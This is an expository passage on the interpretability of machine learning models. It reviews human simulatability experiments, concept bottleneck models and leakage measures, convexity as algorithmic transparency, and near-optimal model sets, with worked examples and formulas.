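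Slack and colleagues disclose a survey fault that affected two of the tree's eight inputs for one dataset. The survey ended early for anyone who received either input, and the recruitment site replaced these people with others who received different ones. The results for trees therefore cover 30 of the planned 32 inputs. The missing inputs could have been harder or easier than the rest, but they probably don't explain the tree's lead of 125 correct answers over logistic regression on the simulation task.

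### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

An operation count treats a model's size as one quantity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, distinguished several kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules. The rules described which foods aliens preferred or which medicines suited them, again so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a proposed one, or said whether changing one fact would make a correct recommendation wrong or a wrong one correct.

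The experimenters varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's answer and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of new concepts, by which they meant combinations of conditions, such as "calm or nodding", that recur in the rules. Among people who answered correctly, each addition had this estimated effect on response time:

| Addition | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
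| One rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One item in each rule's answer | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds, not significant | 0.9 seconds, not significant |

Adding one new concept slowed people down about as much as adding five or six rules. A modeller who met a limit on the number of rules by packing the logic into new concepts could therefore make the model slower to use. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule sets had concentrated on reducing repetition, which mattered least in this study.

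They had also expected people to work faster when a concept had its own name and definition. Instead, separate definitions added about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 with recipes. Participants may have been slower because they had to find two lines instead of reading one long one.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people probably spent more time on harder rules instead of making more mistakes.

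### A formula fitted to survey answers

If experiments show which features of a model make it hard to follow, a formula might predict the difficulty of a new model without another experiment. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried this for mathematical expressions. They generated 1,000 random expressions and had 334 people each answer eight multiple-choice questions.

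Half the questions concerned simulatability. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is close to −1, so the answer is about −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. The team treated these as a test of decomposability, although inputs without meaningful names, such as x₁, do not meet that criterion.

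Virgolin and colleagues pooled the answers to both kinds of question for formulas with the same four counts, which left 73 data points. The score for each was the share of correct answers multiplied by the respondents' average confidence, expressed as a percentage. A linear model fitted to these scores gave

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4s − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, s is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines, and c is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to the result of another.

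The expression 3x₁ − 2x₂ has seven parts, three of which are operations, so it scores 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2. sin(cos(x)) has only three parts, but two are non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other, so it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2. Counting parts alone would have ranked sin(cos(x)) as the simpler expression.

The formula is useful for comparing small expressions. Virgolin and colleagues built it into a program that searches for accurate, easy-to-read formulas. At comparable points in the trade-off, the program mostly found formulas at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised size. They inspected the results and judged them "arguably" more interpretable, but did not test them on people.

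It isn't enough to certify that a model is interpretable. It explains only about half the variation in the scores. A score of 60 could mean that everyone was right but unsure, or that 60% of people were right and everyone was certain. The respondents came from university departments, a mathematics forum and Twitter, so the scores may not apply to loan officers or patients.

The formula also gives impossible scores for larger models. A linear model with p inputs and a constant has 4p + 1 parts and 2p operations, so its score is 78.9 − 1.8p. With 50 inputs the score is −11, but a share of correct answers multiplied by confidence can't be negative. The survey used formulas with at most four variables, so it provides no evidence about models of that size.

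### How the protocol decides the result

Experimenters who want a pass or fail must decide how close an answer has to be. Suppose someone in the apartment experiment ignores the bathrooms and guesses $1,000 per square foot. For an apartment with one bathroom, she leaves out $350,000 − $260,000, so her guess is $90,000 too low. With two bathrooms it is $440,000 too low. Of the ten ordinary test apartments, seven have one bathroom and three have two. If the pass mark is seven correct answers, her result depends on the tolerance:

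| What counts as correct | Correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within $100,000 of the model's exact prediction | 7 | Pass |
| Within $100,000 of the rounded prediction on the screen | 6 | Fail |
| Within 10% of the exact prediction | 4 | Fail |
| Within $50,000 of the exact prediction | 0 | Fail |

The choice of test apartments matters as much. She ignores the number of bathrooms, one of the model's two inputs, but at the first tolerance she would still get every answer right if all the apartments had one bathroom. If they all had two, she would get every answer wrong.

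Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting average errors, which would be $195,000 for this participant. They can use averages to compare groups, but not to decide whether any group simulates the model well enough, which depends on the purpose. The small model's own predictions for these ten apartments were wrong by about $178,000 on average, so a buyer gains little from reproducing them to within $50,000. Someone checking whether a computer had applied the formula correctly would need the exact figure.

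A time limit can make people get questions wrong that they would otherwise answer correctly but slowly. In pilot studies for the rule experiments, Lage and colleagues found that time limits greatly reduced accuracy, because people preferred to answer as time ran out rather than leave a question blank. A set of rules that takes a minute to apply might pass a test with no time limit but fail the same test with a 30-second limit.

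The aids participants are given also change the task. Slack's participants had a worksheet that spelled out each calculation, whereas the JPMorgan staff who misjudged the size of changes in a logistic regression did not have its formula. Hiding the model also tests memory. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports an experiment with 340 people and 27,600 trials, in which participants used a tree or a set of weights to predict a neural network's classifications. They were significantly less accurate when they had to recall the tree than when they could read it, but this drop did not appear with weights.

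The experiment also casts doubt on any general ranking of trees above linear models. Weights helped more in classifying wines by quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more in classifying mushrooms, where they did not. The trees and weights were post-hoc approximations of a network, so the experiment did not directly test transparent models. It is still the closest recent follow-up to the apartment experiments, and no independent replication of them appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

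Results also depend on who takes part and whom the experimenters exclude. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. This removed people who were rushing for the payment, but it also raised accuracy by keeping those who could already do the task. Slack and colleagues used a milder check and kept 93% of their participants. The number of questions also matters. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people predicted the moves of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, with four trials each. One wrong answer lowers a person's score from 100% to 75%, so the test gives only a rough measure of any individual's ability.

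Even a high score does not prove that someone has understood the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from heatmaps that highlighted parts of a graph. Some predicted accurately but, when asked, described the wrong pattern as the one the classifier used. The heatmaps imitated post-hoc explanations, but the apartment example shows that a reader of a transparent model can also predict correctly using the wrong rule. Asking participants to state the rule, or choosing inputs on which likely shortcuts fail, would catch some of these cases.

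Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have begun to use language models as participants. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model or a person reads a description of the task, studies examples of a model's outputs, and predicts its outputs on new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) broadly reproduced *ConSim*'s ranking of explanation methods, but a changed protocol raised the scores for eight of ten kinds of prompt. The paper also warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A language model that can do the task itself may predict the right output without them, and its score then doesn't show whether a person could follow the model.

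## Concept bottleneck models: are the inputs themselves understandable?

Most participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment could run a decision tree whose inputs were named with letters, but nobody could have judged whether its answers were sensible. Lipton's decomposability criterion addresses this by requiring every input and parameter to have an intuitive meaning.

Inputs named only by letters fail the criterion, and heavily engineered ones usually fail too. Suppose a statistical program creates an input equal to 0.6 times standardised income minus 0.8 times the standardised age of the oldest account. Anyone can calculate it, but nobody has a word for what it measures or knows whether a higher value should raise the risk. A debt ratio is also calculated, but lenders understand it well, so processing alone doesn't make an input fail. The criterion doesn't specify where to draw the line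 between these cases.

### Engineered inputs or raw data

Lipton argues that choosing a linear model over a deep network often means giving up decomposability to gain algorithmic transparency. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to reach comparable accuracy, while deep networks take raw or lightly processed data, which people recognise.

Temperatures and blood tests are easier to understand as inputs than the pixels of an image, because people recognise a photograph but not its 406th pixel. For example, a decision tree of depth three that classifies handwritten digits using five nameable inputs (average brightness, brightness of the outline, number of corners, width and height) gets only 33% of its training images right. But at least some of its rules make sense, such as classifying a digit as "1" if it is less than 7.5 pixels wide. A tree of the same depth that uses the 784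 raw pixel values gets 50% right, which a tree with the nameable inputs reaches only at a depth of about ten, but nobody can say why training picked those particular pixels. A person can follow either tree of depth three by hand, so the two are equally simulatable, but only the tree with nameable inputs is decomposable.

Pixels can still mean something together. When displayed as an image, a linear digit classifier's weights for "0" form a ring with a blank centre. A reader understands that picture even though no single weight has a meaning, so a test that checks each input separately would miss the pattern.

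### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to combine raw data with nameable inputs. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g is a deep network that turns an image x into a score for each named concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs". The function f predicts the label, such as the species, from those scores alone. Training requires someone to label the concepts in every image as well as the final answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of doing it:

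- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from images, and fits f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ gives priority to the label.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts.

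| Model | X-rays: error in grade (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The concept predictions for birds were wrong only about 3% of the time.

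The named layer also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and let f recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true values from the dataset. On X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the result shows what would happen if a person's corrections always matched the dataset.

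Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model jointly with a small λ, and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. If the scores had represented only the named concepts, correcting them should not have made the predictions worse.

### How a score carries more than its name

The usual explanation is leakage, which means that a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after. An invented example shows how this happens. Two equally common bird species, A and B, each have black wings half the time, so wing colour gives no clue to the species. A network scores each photograph for "black wings":

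| | Black wings | Brown wings |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Species B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every predicted wing colour is correct, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the scores also differ between the species, because 0.9 and 0.2 occur only for A, and 0.8 and 0.1 only for B. The function f can learn this pattern and predict the species perfectly, even though wing colour should be useless for telling them apart. Someone who looked only at the concept names would wrongly conclude that wing colour distinguishes the species.

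Correcting a concept score may then make the predicted label wrong. Suppose a black-winged bird of species B gets a black-wing score of 0.1 by mistake. The model still predicts the right species, because 0.1 is a value for B in f's training data. A birdwatcher now corrects the wing colour, and the software sets the score to 1. The closest value in the training data is 0.9, which belongs to A, so the model may now predict the wrong species.

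Joint training encourages such patterns because they reduce the label error without hurting concept accuracy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the patterns can arise even when training does not encourage them, because a score reflects how far an image is from the borderline between "yes" and "no". If the feathers of species A are slightly darker overall, its photographs are further towards the "black" side, and its scores are higher whatever the colour of its wings.

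### Concepts that should have been useless

Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no" and gave no information about whether a digit was odd. They also trained the concept network first, without the odd-or-even labels. A classifier that received only the two scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied.

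They also left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had named scores for only two of them. Knowing only those two allows at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the answer whenever they differ. After joint training, the model was more than 90% accurate. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a score without leakage.

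Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found the same effect on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models that each used a single concept, and compared their errors with those of a model given the concept's true value. Errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 with the true values and from 0.44 to 0.50 with the jointly trained scores. For one concept the error fell from 0.80 to 0.44, so most of that score's usefulness came from information other than the concept itself. Independent and sequential training produced errors much closer to those of the true values. Leakage therefore seems weaker without joint training on these data, although Mahinpei and colleagues' results on digits show that it can still occur.

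An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. It reports that the model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, and that accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, with rounded ones.

Even when concept scores are rounded to yes or no, a long list of concepts can support accurate predictions without any of them being relevant in the way a reader would assume. Mahinpei and colleagues also created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, a classifier could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time from the yes-or-no labels alone, and 92% of the time from unrounded scores.

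### Measuring the extra information

Concept accuracy tests whether a score contains information about the concept it is named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on an older distinction between sufficient representations, which keep all the relevant information, and minimal ones, which keep no other information. Leakage is a failure of minimality, so it has to be measured separately from concept accuracy.

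Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two. Both use entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information, I, which is how many bits of that uncertainty disappear once another quantity is known. Concepts-task leakage compares what a score ĉᵢ reveals about the label y with what the true concept cᵢ reveals:

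CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

In the two-species example, the label has an entropy of one bit. Knowing the true wing colour removes none of that entropy and knowing the score removes all of it, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If the pattern in the scores identified the species for only 90% of photographs, CTL would be 0.53.

The other measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do:

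ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the model also has a score for "long beak", which encodes the species in the same way. Beak length itself is unrelated to wing colour or species. Each score has four equally common values, so its entropy is two bits, and the two scores share one bit, the species. ICL is therefore 1/2 − 0 = 0.5.

Parisini and colleagues use two models of computer-generated shapes to show why leakage measures are needed. Both models predicted concepts and labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When the team replaced the concept scores with the true concepts, one model was as accurate as the true concepts allow, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage measures differed between the two models. They were also close to zero for models with rounded scores, while an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was not.

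Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy after full correction ranged from 0.49 for images of skin lesions to 0.84, with 0.72 for birds. CTL therefore accounts for between a quarter and 70% of the differences between models in this loss. The comparison is slightly awkward because Parisini and colleagues use behaviour under correction to validate the new measures, yet consider it a coarse indicator that misses some leakage.

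Neither measure has a cut-off. The team's rule for comparing two models is that one leaks more if it is clearly worse on at least one measure and no better on the other. If each model is better on a different measure, the rule doesn't rank them.

Other groups have defined leakage differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the scores, and averages the amount by which the second does better as concepts are added one by one. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also estimate the extra information with a classifier, and report that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adopts CTL and ICL but changes the second formula, subtracting the true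 concepts' shared information before dividing:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)))

This change can reverse the verdict. Suppose black-winged birds always have long beaks and brown-winged birds never do, and each score still reveals the species. Each true concept then carries one bit, which the two concepts share, and each score carries two bits, which the two scores share. The original formula gives 2/2 − 1/1 = 0, while the changed one gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A regulator who set a limit on ICL would have to specify which formula to use.

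CTL and ICL also examine scores only one at a time or in pairs. If one score encoded a coin toss and another encoded whether the toss matched the species, both measures would be zero, even though the two scores together would reveal the species. Training may never produce a case this contrived, but a model with 112 scores could contain milder versions of it.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

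*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete and a model restricted to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. It calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes.

His main example is a bird model with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Next to the 22 named scores, f receives 500 unnamed ones. An extra term in training penalises label errors that remain after all the named scores have their true values, so the model learns to respond to corrections. He compares it with an independently trained model that has only the 22 concepts:

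| | 22 named scores | 22 named and 500 unnamed scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |

The larger model also benefited more from corrections. For a typical species, about four of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear in what sense the larger model is less interpretable, and that most claims that it is can't be proved wrong without an agreed definition of interpretability.

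Lipton's criterion supplies a definition, and the larger model fails it because 500 of its 522 inputs have no meaning that anyone can state. The agreement between the largest weights is reassuring about how the model uses the concepts, but 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Those 500 inputs probably determine many predictions, given how much accuracy they add.

His practical argument is stronger. A bird identification app that is right 73% of the time and can partly explain itself is more useful than one that is right 48% of the time. The cancer example from Parisini and colleagues is different. A model recommends treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade contains hidden information about the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the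 recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues advise against a concept-based model when the available concepts don't predict the outcome well enough.

Unnamed inputs are less dangerous than leakage inside a named score, since a reader can at least see that they have no names. But a tester has to measure CTL on everything that f receives, because measuring it only on the named scores could show almost no leakage for a model that relies mainly on unnamed inputs.

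### Four ways to test an input

The evidence suggests four tests, which differ in what they check and in how close they come to a yes or no:

| Question | What the tester does | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Do people give the input the same meaning? | Has several people label the same cases | The tester must choose a level of agreement |
| Does the score change only when the named thing changes? | Alters one thing in an image and compares the scores | None for a single pair of images if scores are rounded, but the tester must choose how many failures to allow |
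| Does the score contain extra information about the label? | Computes CTL, or uses concepts that are irrelevant by design | Zero, or accuracy no better than chance, with a margin for estimation error |
| Do corrections help? | Replaces scores with true values | Zero change in accuracy, or the accuracy of an ordinary network |

Shared meaning comes first, because the other tests assume that each concept has a true value. That assumption is doubtful for many of the datasets in use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on these models and marked eight as having subjective concepts, including the most popular, the bird dataset. Koh and colleagues dealt with noisy bird labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had the label "black wings", every crow got it. This produces clean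 labels but hides how often people disagreed.

A test of agreement has to allow for chance. If a feature is rare and two people each answer "yes" at random for 5% of photographs, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. These two people would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. The formula does not determine what score is high enough.

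For the second test, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" didn't highlight the legs, even in an independently trained model. The majority vote may partly explain this. If all birds of a species have the same concept labels, a network can learn to predict "leg colour" from anything that identifies the species. But saliency maps are also post-hoc explanations, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect the maps may be unsuited to these models.

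A more direct test is to alter the image. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird onto a new background, matching backgrounds to species in the training data and shuffling them in the test data. About 7% of concept predictions were wrong, compared with 3% on the original photographs. The background doesn't show a bird's wings or any other part of it, so this suggests that the scores partly depended on the background, although the pasted images may also have been harder in other ways. Skirzyński and colleagues' artificial dataset of robot drawings would allow a cleaner test. Each robot is defined by nine body parts with known values, so a tester could change only the feet and check whether the score for the head changes.

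The test of corrections comes closest to giving a useful yes-or-no answer, but passing it doesn't prove that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Parisini and colleagues point out that poor results after correction always indicate leakage in a concept bottleneck model, but good results don't rule it out. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the penalty that encourages a response to corrections, but never trained it to predict the concepts. Corrections still improved its accuracy, although the neurons that stood for the concepts matched them with an AUC of only about 0.81.

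Whether a concept model passes also depends on what it is compared with. Skirzyński and colleagues define its gain as its accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. In Koh and colleagues' results for birds, the joint model starts 2.4 percentage points behind the ordinary network, so corrections must add more than that before the gain is positive. Corrections also take people's time. For a model that handles some cases alone and refers the rest to people, Skirzyński and colleagues measure the work saved as the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of concepts that people check. Checking 30% of the concepts could therefore double the share of cases handled, from 20% to 40%, and still reduce the work saved from 20% to 10%.

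## Convex training: a provable property of the learning procedure

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the procedure that trains a model, while counts of model size, reading experiments and leakage measures are all tests of the trained model. A proof, usually based on convexity, can settle whether a procedure has this property, with no need to recruit participants or choose a cut-off.

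### What convexity guarantees

Training looks for the weights with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any two sets of weights u and v, and any t between 0 and 1,

L(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

In logistic regression, a borrower with weighted sum z adds log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to the loss if they defaulted and log(1 + eᶻ) if they repaid. Both curves have the second derivative p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of default. This is never negative, so both curves are convex in z. Along a straight line from weights u to weights v, z changes at a constant rate, so each borrower's loss is also convex in the weights. The total loss is the sum of these losses, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

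It follows that every local minimum is a global one. If u were a local minimum and some other point v had a lower loss, then by the inequality every point between u and v would also have a lower loss than u. Some of those points are arbitrarily close to u, so u could not be a local minimum. Training that keeps reducing the loss therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

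A convex loss can have more than one best set of weights, because a valley with a flat floor is convex too. Strict convexity rules this out. It means the two sides of the inequality are equal only when u = v or t is 0 or 1, so if two different sets of weights tied for the lowest loss, their average would have an even lower loss, which is a contradiction. Even a strictly convex loss may have no minimum. For example, e⁻ʷ keeps falling toward 0 as w grows but never reaches it.

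### Two datasets that break the guarantee

Suppose a lender's data contain the same debt column twice, so that x₁ = x₂ for everyone. Then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and only the total of the two weights affects the predictions. If the best total is 2, the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all have the lowest loss. Depending on which pair training returns, a reader of the coefficients would conclude that the second column is irrelevant, that it matters as much as the first, or that it lowers the risk.

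The other failure occurs when the inputs separate the two outcomes perfectly. Suppose everyone who missed a payment (x = 1) defaulted and everyone else (x = −1) repaid. With one weight and no constant, the average loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. Increasing the weight always lowers the loss, so no finite weight minimizes it, and the weight the software returns depends on when it stopped.

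Lipton's claim that training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution therefore needs a condition. One sufficient condition is that the loss includes a ridge penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₚ²), where λ is a positive number the modeller chooses. *ElliCE* (2026) gives the reason in terms of the loss's second derivatives. The logistic part never curves downwards and the penalty curves upwards in every direction, so their sum is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. The penalty also grows without limit as the weights do, so a minimum exists.

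For the duplicated columns, the squares of the weights add up to 4 for (2, 0), 34 for (5, −3) and 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty selects an even split, which nothing in the data favours. For the separable data, the best weight becomes 1.63 if λ is 0.1 and 3.36 if λ is 0.01. The predicted risk for someone who missed a payment is then 84% or 97%. The answer is unique for each λ, but it depends on which λ the modeller chooses.

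This gives a pass-or-fail test that two testers can apply to the training formula without seeing any data. To pass, the loss must be convex and a ridge penalty must apply to every weight. A method's name doesn't determine whether it passes. For example, Billa and colleagues tuned logistic regression for their benchmark with options that included a ridge penalty and no penalty, so the guarantee could hold on one dataset and fail on another.

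### Provable training without a readable model

Some models pass this test, or come close, even though hardly anyone could read them. A kernel support vector machine, for example, has convex training. It makes a prediction by scoring how similar the new case is to each stored training case, using a function called the kernel, and adding up the weighted scores. If it stores 2,000 cases, one prediction takes 2,000 similarity calculations, and each weight belongs to a past case rather than to an input such as debt.

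Neural networks are the usual example of models that fail this criterion. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. The loss is not convex in these weights. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the predictions, so both arrangements have the same loss. The average of two minima of a convex loss is also a minimum, but averaging these two arrangements makes the two neurons identical, which usually gives a worse network.

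Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found a convex problem with the same lowest loss. On a fixed dataset, each neuron is active for some cases and silent for the others, and only a finite number of these on-off patterns are possible. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron is a linear function of the inputs wherever it is active. The convex problem therefore has these ingredients:

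- Each pattern gets two sets of weights, one for neurons that raise the output and one for neurons that lower it.
- Inequalities keep each set of weights consistent with its pattern.
- A penalty pushes most of the sets to zero, and each one that remains becomes a neuron.

The result applies to networks trained with a ridge-type penalty on all their weights. The network also needs enough neurons, but never more than the number of training cases plus one. The convex problem has no local minima worse than the best solution, but *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* notes that this solution may not be unique, because merging two neurons that point in the same direction leaves the loss unchanged. The network's own loss is still not convex, so ordinary training can settle on weights that are not the best.

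The method is practical only for data with few dimensions. By the paper's formula, 100 training cases allow at most 200 patterns with two independent inputs and about 3.8 trillion with ten. Pilanci and Ergen suggest using a random sample of patterns. They found that this often worked better than ordinary training, but the guarantee then covers only the reduced problem. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the approach to two- or three-layer convolutional networks, which process images.

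Convex training does not make a network easier to interpret. Ordinary training may even reach the same weights, but it would not provide a proof that the network's loss is the lowest possible, as the convex method does.

### Readable models without convex training

Small decision trees have the opposite problem. Each question is either included or left out, so there is no smooth loss to follow downhill, and most software greedily picks the question that helps most at each step. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a guarantor or collateral but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the applicants with a guarantor are approved, and so are half of those without one. The same is true of collateral. A greedy program that requires every question to improve the predictions would therefore ask none, although a tree with three questions makes no mistakes.

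Some programs can prove that a solution is the best without relying on convexity. Those that found the optimal sparse trees in Billa and colleagues' benchmark rule out whole groups of trees until no better tree can remain, which is why they took so much longer than greedy programs. Such searches don't always finish. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained points-based scores with whole-number weights to predict which prisoners would reoffend. A person could apply the resulting scores by hand, but the solver had not proved any of them optimal after four hours.

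Some methods of fitting additive models are convex and others are not. Fitting spline curves by minimizing the logistic loss plus a fixed penalty on bends is a convex problem. An EBM adds small trees one at a time and usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so its curves depend on the order of the inputs, the size of each step and the number of rounds. This is one reason fitting methods of similar accuracy can produce contradictory curves.

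Convexity therefore doesn't indicate whether people understand the model. It does make training reproducible, because an auditor with the data, the formula and λ can retrain the model and should get the same weights, apart from rounding. But reproducibility doesn't require convexity, because a greedy tree program with a fixed tie-breaking rule also returns the same tree every time.

### How the criterion changed meaning

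The 2019 review that turned Lipton's three criteria into a table defined algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. Its example was still the well-understood error surface of linear models, so the review combined this meaning with Lipton's. In the 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues use the term without Lipton's meaning, applying it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is "fully open and can be scrutinized".

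The two meanings give different verdicts:

| Model | Does training have one provably best solution? | Can a person follow the path from input to output? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | Yes | Yes, if it has few inputs |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | Depends on the data | Yes, if it has few inputs |
| Kernel support vector machine | Yes, apart from special cases | Only in principle |
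| Small tree from a greedy program | No guarantee | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Trivially, since training only stores the data | Yes, if there are few cases and inputs |
| Deep network with published weights | No guarantee | Only in principle |

The change explains the review's crosses for support vector machines, which look odd under Lipton's definition. But the newer meaning is hard to test. If "open" means someone could write down every calculation, a deep network with published weights qualifies. If it means a person could follow them in reasonable time, the criterion duplicates simulatability.

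A claim that a model is algorithmically transparent therefore has to specify whether it means that retraining will reproduce the model, which a proof of convexity can support, or that a customer can follow a decision. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Billa and colleagues give a different label to logistic regression, the method for which Lipton's property is best established. They give each method only one label, so they don't deny that logistic regression has the property, but a reader using Lipton's definition could easily conclude that it lacks it.

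### Many good models around one optimum

Even a provably unique optimum may be only slightly better than many other models. These models make up the near-optimal set. For a class F with best model f* and a margin ε, it is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), researchers typically choose a margin corresponding to a 1–3% drop in accuracy.

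The duplicated debt column shows that very different weights can do almost as well as the unique best ones. If λ is 0.001 and the best weights are (1, 1), changing them to (4, −2) leaves every prediction the same and raises the penalty by 0.009. With a margin of 0.01, the near-optimal set therefore includes this model, in which the second column lowers the risk. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, *ElliCE* approximates the near-optimal set with an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions where the loss is flattest.

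Near-optimal models can also disagree about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures of this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the near-optimal set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the lender switched to one other model in that set.

Their worked example has the same structure as the lender who wants a guarantor or collateral but not both. With 25 applicants of each kind, no linear model can classify more than 75 correctly, and four different models achieve this:

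| Guarantor | Collateral | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
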